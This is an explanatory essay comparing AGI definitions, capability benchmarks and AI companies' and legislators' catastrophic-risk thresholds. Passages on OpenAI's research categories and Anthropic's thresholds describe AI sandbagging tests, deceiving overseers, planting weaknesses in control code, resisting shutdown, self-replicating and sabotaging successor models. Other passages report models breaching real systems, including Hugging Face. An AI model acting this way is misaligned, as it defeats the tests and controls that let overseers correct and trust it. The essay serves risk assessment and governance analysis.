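Burnell and colleagues consider it possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition do not matter in artificial systems, and they expect AI to have abilities that people lack. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how it works internally, and would test it together with its built-in tools. A system that stores its memories in files could therefore earn credit that Hendrycks and colleagues might withhold. However, tools can undermine a test of memory, because a system that looks up a historical event online shows only how well it can search.

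The framework also leaves out propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. Burnell and colleagues say these will strongly affect safety and need their own tests.

Repeated runs of the same task can also give very different results, so Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty in each score. Google DeepMind later released a separate test of consistency, with 544 prompts that check whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

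### What the competition produced

The 2026 framework does not score any real system, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Good tests did not yet exist for much of its list of abilities. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition on the data science platform Kaggle to fill the largest gaps, in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to build tests and competed for $200,000 in prizes.

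*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, written by a co-designer of Turn Bench, explains this set of simple games, which was one of the winning entries for executive functions. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. One model, Claude Haiku, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake but kept building.

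In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and the pattern may later reverse. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept rechecking worse ones until about the thirteenth, when the pattern reversed. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

These failures are informative because the games isolate one weakness, the inability to drop a failing plan, which could also ruin a long cyberattack. But five testers fall far short of the representative sample in DeepMind's protocol, and the designer concedes that Turn Bench doesn't resemble real work and that its results are unstable when the prompts are reworded.

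nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that a grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints that an AI had written another winning entry. Even flawless winning entries would have covered only five of the ten faculties.

### Human factors and machine differences

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and AI systems may vary in quite different ways. People have broadly similar brains and childhoods, whereas AI systems differ in their training data, their size and the kinds of input they accept. GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for general knowledge and zero for reasoning, and GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store memories. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and that an extreme imbalance usually goes with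 some impairment.

The same question can measure different things in a person and a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues include counting the letter "r" in "raspberry" as a test of reading. A child who gets it wrong may not read well. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word it can use correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one by one because a system might pass a broader task by using a strength to hide a weakness. Their total score does not require the abilities to rise and fall together in machines. They also warn against concluding from uneven scores that intelligence is too jagged to study systematically. Burnell and colleagues more modestly call their list a starting point that will need new entries as AI develops abilities of its own.

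This answer is good enough for a definition. If AGI means an AI that matches an educated adult, then it needs the adult's abilities, however those abilities cluster in machines. But the clustering matters for predicting what an AI can do. A psychologist can give someone a few reasoning puzzles and forecast how that person will do on others, because studies of many people have found that such scores correlate. The same method works for AI only if the scores also correlate across AI systems, which researchers have to establish with factor analyses of the systems themselves.

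The link between test scores and practical work also needs evidence. Decades of research connect people's test results with professional success, but *Designing Games for LLMs* observes that little such research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such connections. Until they do, a score of zero for long-term memory is a reason to test whether a system can sustain a week-long attack, but it cannot replace that test.

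## Levels of performance and generality

Some researchers grade an AI by how many tasks it can do and how well, rather than by its mental faculties. A system that keeps notes in a file then ranks equal to one that remembers unaided if both do the same work equally well. This approach suits a danger checklist, which also has no reason to require that an AI work the way a human mind does.

A prominent version is the Levels of AGI framework from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions of AGI and similar ideas, and drew six principles from them:

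1. **Judge capabilities, not processes.** A system doesn't have to think as people do.
2. **Count both generality and performance.** A chatbot that attempts everything but often gets it wrong does not qualify.
3. **Require cognitive tasks, not physical ones.** The cognitive tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill.
4. **Judge potential, not deployment.** A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it out of that job.
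5. **Use tasks that people value in real life.** These may be harder to score than standard tests.
6. **Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.** The model here is the car industry's scale of driving automation.

### The grid

The framework is a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of tasks. The examples date from September 2023.

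| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
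| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"Skilled adults" means people who already have the skill in question, so testers would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English, and its virology only with that of virologists. The 90th percentile is therefore much harder to reach here than in DeepMind's later cognitive profiles, where Burnell and colleagues compare AI with the general adult public.

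Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although their standard calls for a comparison with people who have learned to draw. They add that most users got only Competent results because good prompts were hard to write. A skilled attacker would not have that problem, so a danger checklist should use the higher rating.

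A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues called it an Emerging AGI. A system could outperform every human at a few tasks and still be rated Emerging.

### Why learning stays and consciousness goes

Morris and colleagues leave out consciousness because it concerns how a system works, and because scientists do not agree on how to detect it in a machine. They leave out physical skill because robots lag behind software and most definitions of AGI do not require a body. They think physical skill would make a system more general but should not be a requirement. They accept that an AI might need a body to learn some things about the world. If so, a system without one should do badly on the cognitive tasks that depend on that knowledge,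 and this weakness would show up in the grid without a separate entry for bodies.

Learning remains a requirement for generality because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. A general system has to acquire skills that nobody trained into it, choose a sensible way to learn them, and recognise when it needs help from a person. Learning also belongs on a danger checklist because a system that can pick up new skills after its release may gain an ability it lacked when testers examined it.

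### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues describe how people use an AI on a separate scale of autonomy, because the AI's place on the grid does not determine its use. The scale has six steps: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. At the consultant step, a person calls on the AI for substantial work such as summarising a set of documents, and the risks include trusting its answers too much and targeted manipulation. At the agent step, the AI works entirely on its own, and the risks are concentration of power and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that people did not intend.

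Better AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose the level. Someone learning to drive, for example, may need an ordinary car even when fully self-driving ones are on sale. A company can turn a model from a consultant into an agent by letting it act without approval, which changes the model's access but not its capability.

The definition of the highest level of autonomy is awkward for a danger checklist. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI can act as people intend without continuous oversight, consulting them when needed. But a company may let a system run alone before anyone has shown that it meets that condition, and the checklist most needs to catch this case.

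### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the definition's focus on results and place it at about their Exceptional level. They object that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They also think a definition based on economic value implies that people must put the system to work, even though legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system out of the economy. The charter also includes autonomy in the definition, while Morris and colleagues measure it separately.

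Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues welcome the long, realistic task but warn that making profit the only goal could encourage misaligned behaviour.

Economic value is a poor guide to danger because few jobs involve causing harm, such as releasing a virus. Legitimate jobs in virology and computer security require many of the same skills as an attack, but an AI could have all those skills and still fall far short of doing most economically valuable work, which also includes accountancy, teaching and law.

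### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks. In 2019 he proposed defining it as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after a million practice games and the other after ten. They would get the same rating for that game on the grid, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

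The ARC Prize Foundation built its latest test on this definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. This is almost the opposite of the fifth principle of Morris and colleagues, which calls for tasks that people value in real life. Chollet's approach needs tasks that nobody has practised, because otherwise a high score might reflect knowledge the system already had.

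For each level of a game, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical successful human takes by the number the AI takes, then square the result to get the AI's score. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If the AI needed 100, it scores 1%. The squaring penalises a system that tries moves blindly until something works. Later levels count for more.

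The Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and included only those that at least two of them could finish. An individual might therefore fail many of them.

### From under 1% to 100%

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose extremely quickly in 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
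| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models. In July, frontier models scored about 99% on its public set with a custom harness, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. On the standard setup, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra with a score of 81.2%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

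The two setups differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. These features can greatly improve performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game with them switched on, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

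ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. The adapted score is the better guide to danger because an attacker would switch the features on.

GPT-6 Astra, the September model, also learned efficiently. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. But the score counts only moves in the game, not the computation used to choose them. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while human players received about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

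A perfect score does not show that a system can learn anything a person can. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also expects many failures on open-ended tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes such a failure in the November model, which solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted. The scores also do not settle whether a model meets OpenAI's own definition. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on the September model's two results, notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work.

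Fast learning could matter a great deal in an attack. An intruder who makes fewer wrong moves in an unfamiliar computer network has fewer chances to set off an alarm. But ARC-AGI-3 would have been a poor warning threshold, because the best score on the standard setup rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months, which would have left little time to prepare safeguards. The Foundation also treats the gap between AI and people as a moving target and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of invention, in early 2027. It is reasonable for researchers to replace a test that AI has mastered, but a company needs to keep its safety threshold fixed after a model crosses it.

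### The grid as a danger checklist

The grid alone cannot establish a system's level, because Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They left open which tasks should count, whether any should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but probably below 100%. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, since no list could cover everything a general intelligence can do. This openness is sensible for research, but a company under commercial pressure could argue for years about whether its model had reached a given level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, adds that the framework has no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests, and that these decisions remain tied to the institution that wrote it.

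Even a complete task list would not solve the bigger problem that a system can be weak at most tasks and dangerous because of one. A model that designs viruses better than 99% of virologists but is no better than an unskilled person at everything else would rate only as Emerging as a general system. Rated on virology alone, it would be an Exceptional narrow system, in the same cell as Deep Blue. The grid shows how good a narrow system is but not what it is good at, which matters far more for safety.

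Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains its skills may affect how dangerous it is, for example if it learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. They also lean towards including tests of deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry in a future benchmark, though they worry that malicious people could use public tests to train models for those abilities. These tests would help only if each had its own threshold, because an overall rating across hundreds of ordinary tasks would hide a high score in biochemistry.

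The best reply is that nobody can foresee every route to harm, which is also a reason to use broad lists of human abilities. Morris and colleagues note that AI systems may develop abilities their developers did not anticipate, and that a superhuman system might do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. Breadth is a reasonable proxy for this risk because a broad system is more likely to have the skills an unforeseen route to harm requires.

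A simple calculation shows how much breadth could matter. Suppose an unforeseen route needs three of ten skills, and every set of three is equally likely. Of the 120 possible sets, a system with five of the skills can cover 10, or 8%, while a system with eight can cover 56, or 47%. The three extra skills make the system nearly six times as likely to be able to complete the route alone.

An AI acting alone would need all three skills, but a criminal gang that already has two of them needs an AI with only the third. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from narrow systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, to come mostly from how people use them. They associate the top two levels with extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators. Breadth is therefore most useful for assessing systems that act without skilled human help, and much less useful for assessing misuse.

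A warning based on breadth would also need a finer measure than the grid's two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid for classing systems only as narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Such a scale could show a system spreading from one field into many before it became good at most things, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

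## Company and legal thresholds built on routes to catastrophe

Several companies that build the most capable models decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by starting from a catastrophe, working out what someone would need to cause it, and listing only the abilities that an AI could supply. They do not use broad ratings for this decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rests on the view that a limited number of abilities could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It leaves even impressive abilities off the list if they open no route to harm on that scale.

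Knowing the route to catastrophe helps a company decide what to test and what to block, whereas a score of 4 out of 10 for working memory would help little with either. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies a person (a novice with basic technical training), a task (creating a known threat) and a comparison (the tools available in 2021). Testers can assess how much a model would help that person at each stage, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so engineers can concentrate on blocking help with the hardest stages.

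The fixed comparison date also lets testers measure cumulative improvement. If they compared each new model only with the previous one, ten small improvements could turn a novice into a competent weapon maker without any single model crossing the threshold.

### Five texts compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its ninth version in less than three years. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's policy, which the company last updated in April 2026. Two legal texts address similar subjects: the EU's voluntary code under its AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

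| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Critical level | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research | Critical level | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Tracked | Critical level | Yes | Yes |
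| Automated AI research | Yes | Tracked | Critical levels | As a source of risk | No |
| Manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Critical level, added in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Under research | Within the AI research levels | Yes | Yes |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only route to catastrophe that all five texts treat as a full entry. Anthropic's lack of a threshold for hacking is the most surprising gap, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models breached real systems during tests.

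### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic calls for stronger safeguards when an AI reaches any of these points:

- **Known weapons.** The AI can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons.** The AI can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
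- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the AI and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what it is doing. It could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

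Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons almost exactly describes a bottleneck. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but still needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model meets the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. A model that only wrote better laboratory notes would not meet it, because the team can already write its own.

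The threshold for misaligned AI depends on both a model's capability and its access. A company could bring a model below the threshold without changing the model, by withdrawing its permissions, which is why Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold". Anthropic thinks the threshold currently applies mainly to systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

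Although automated research does not kill anyone directly, Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly, before anyone had prepared for them. The company currently tests only for automated AI research, since this is probably where AI is strongest and where progress is easiest to assess.

### How Anthropic tests for automated research

One of the two ways to meet this threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as up to five times what those people cost. An AI that could do all the work at ten times the cost would not meet this condition.

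The other is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic has to see or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and at twice the fastest rate the field sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computing power, caused much of the increase, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

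Anthropic illustrates what doubling means with a year in which computing power for training grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient. Together these make

3 × 3 = 9

so the year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Twice the rate means two such years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9 = 81, so the yearly gain would be 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, since people's work is only one of the things that progress depends on.

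The company has had to clarify this test repeatedly. Version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic's record of changes (2026), some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company ruled out this reading in version 3.1, in April. In version 3.4, in July, it addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down.

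Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but the overall rate would be the same as before the shortage. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. It argues that the trend may continue if the obstacles to progress grow as fast as the AI's help.

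That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes the warning depend on how long other factors, such as the shortage in this example, hold progress back. If the shortage ended suddenly, progress could double almost at once, and the AI that made this possible would already be in use. Separately measuring how much AI contributes to research would give earlier warning. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

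### OpenAI's categories and levels

OpenAI tracks three categories and gives each a High and a Critical level:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal |
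| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

High means that a model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. Critical means that a model opens a new kind of route to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, because even an unreleased model could do harm if it escaped or someone stole it. The 2025 text does not specify these safeguards, and it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked them out.

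OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is far more demanding than Anthropic's test of doubled progress. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. Applying that fivefold rate to Anthropic's ninefold year would give 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, but a large acceleration could meet Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's.

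OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in a safety test from the way the model performs in real use.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
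- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers, for example, or planting weaknesses in the code that is meant to control the model.
- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone make or obtain such weapons.

Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are dangerous mainly because they could defeat the tests and controls that the tracked categories depend on. OpenAI defines both as an "ability and propensity", so the definitions cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

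### Five criteria for a place on the list

To become a tracked category, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which the ability leads to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm reaches the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
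4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the harm with the tools of 2021, at least at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has begun.

These criteria exclude most entries on the human-ability lists. They rule out hearing at the start, for example, because nobody has described how an AI's hearing would cause mass deaths. But they include no check on whether a measure of general capability would give the same warning, so several abilities that always improve together could all qualify.

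Measurability is the most debatable criterion because it concerns the state of testing, not the size of the danger. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list in 2025, although a nuclear weapon could easily cause harm on the scale the framework covers. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody outside government can fully study the problem. It also pointed to physical barriers such as access to fissile material. Those barriers are a good reason to expect little uplift from an AI, but the secrecy is only a reason to let government experts do the testing.

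### What became of OpenAI's rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical-level hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and better reflect future models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, dates most of the framework to December 2023, although OpenAI reworked its categories and levels in 2025.

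OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, announced the release of GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, still under the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026.

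OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring close monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in such training or in tests. Because this requirement depends on overall capability, it applies even to a model that has not reached a threshold on any route to catastrophe. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face because, according to Constantin's account of remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that begins only when a test detects a specific danger fails when the company misjudges the model, so there is a good case for tying basic monitoring to general capability.

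### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and accelerating or automating AI research. The company reviews the safety case for any model that has reached one of these levels before releasing it. If a model has reached a level for advanced AI research, the company also requires a review before using it internally on a large scale.

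An earlier version explored separate levels for "instrumental reasoning" as a warning that a model was starting to think deceptively. As Flynn and colleagues explain, the 2025 version covers much of this danger in its levels for AI research. A model good enough to accelerate AI research is likely to work inside the systems that produce other models, where it could do great damage if it resisted its operators' instructions. The approach therefore considers both what a capable model can do and where people will probably use it.

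In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in certain domains to identify less extreme risks sooner. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed its "low" and "medium" ratings because they had played no part in its decisions. Both choices make sense, because an early level is useful only if someone acts on it, for example by starting work on safeguards that take months to build. If a company waits for the critical level before starting that work, the model may reach that level before the safeguards are ready.

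### The legal lists

The EU code requires companies to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the European and Californian rules, covers the same four. It describes loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

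SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

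California's threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 100 people would count as catastrophic under the law but fall far below the "thousands" that OpenAI's framework requires. A company can therefore have a legal duty to manage a risk that is too small to track under its voluntary policy. OpenAI keeps both documents for this reason, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

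The two legal lists also define the danger differently. SB 53 defines it by what a model does in an incident, while the EU code also directs companies to examine the capabilities, propensities and access that could lead to one. SB 53's approach gives a court clearer questions to answer after a disaster, but testers trying to prevent one need the detail in the EU code.

### Entries that came and went

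The history of persuasion suggests that companies can study the same routes to harm and still list different abilities, so the routes alone don't settle what belongs on the list. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Critical level for persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes that level as covering content strong enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests.

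OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which limit use in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its legal framework, where it calls its approach exploratory. The company still prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

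Autonomous replication is also no longer a main entry. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. It admitted that it had chosen the entry partly to have "some threshold" while it worked out the real threats. It also no longer believed that the original level justified the stronger safeguards. The four current thresholds do not mention replication.

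Until the 2025 revision, OpenAI tracked replication under a category called Model Autonomy. The company then split that category in three, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving replication and long-range autonomy to the research list because their threat models were less mature. It also defined replication narrowly. To count, a model must cause severe harm without using any ability that another category already tracks, so a model that hacked into computers to run copies of itself would count mainly as a hacking risk.

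That narrow definition shows a problem with listing replication as an entry. Replication does no harm unless the copies do something else, such as run scams or attack networks. But copies could make a harmful system much harder to switch off and let it attack many targets at once. A list that judges each ability separately therefore tends to underestimate how much replication would add to the damage from other abilities.

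### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risks did not fit its five criteria and many of them needed solutions at the level of society, but it did not go through each one. Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends heavily on how persuasive the model is, because cheaper propaganda is a very different danger from the power to convince almost anyone.

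Both meet the "plausible" criterion. A government could use an AI to flood another country with tailored messages before an election, and a model that could convince almost anyone might talk soldiers or laboratory staff into helping with an attack. But propaganda is many steps removed from mass deaths, which a person with access to a dangerous virus could cause directly.

Persuasion looks weakest on measurability. Researchers can test whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but they cannot ethically try to talk people into a massacre. A small change of opinion in a test may not last or affect what anyone does. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Flynn and colleagues are more hopeful, since they based the new critical level on Google DeepMind's research into how AI manipulates people.

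Cheaper propaganda probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm unless it helped to start a war or a wave of mass violence. A model that could convince almost anyone would easily meet it.

Propaganda existed long before 2021, but OpenAI's "net new" criterion also counts harm at a new scale or a lower cost. No earlier propagandist could hold a million private conversations at once, so even the weaker form could meet the criterion if it let one person do this.

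A slow change in public opinion probably doesn't meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because journalists and rivals have time to respond. Manipulation in the last days before an election is harder to undo, and so is an order an official has already carried out.

On this assessment, cheaper propaganda fails the severity criterion and usually the speed criterion. Extreme persuasion meets every criterion except, perhaps, measurability. That puts it in much the same position as nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved to its research list instead of dropping. If OpenAI had applied its criteria consistently, it would have put extreme persuasion on that list too. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's case for dropping the category "entirely unpersuasive", and reports that OpenAI's own model o3, when it evaluated that case, recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category. OpenAI's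 argument that persuasion needs society-level solutions is not one of the five criteria, and it also applies to pandemics, which need vaccines and hospitals whatever an AI company does.

### What the lists leave out

The requirement for a single or sudden disaster excludes harm that builds up. If criminals used an AI to commit 1,000 separate frauds that each destroyed $2 million worth of property, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near California's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI's fifth criterion similarly excludes gradual harms that people could still put right. This focus is defensible, because a sudden disaster could kill most of the people who would need to learn from it. However, a model that passes every test on such a list could still be harmful.

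Some of the gaps are in what a company must do once a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the 2025 text says little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It also points out that hacking gets special treatment. A High rating for cybersecurity requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, while a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, such as protection against theft. An AI that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to interfere with its successors, so a High rating for self-improvement seems to call for safeguards against misalignment at least as much.

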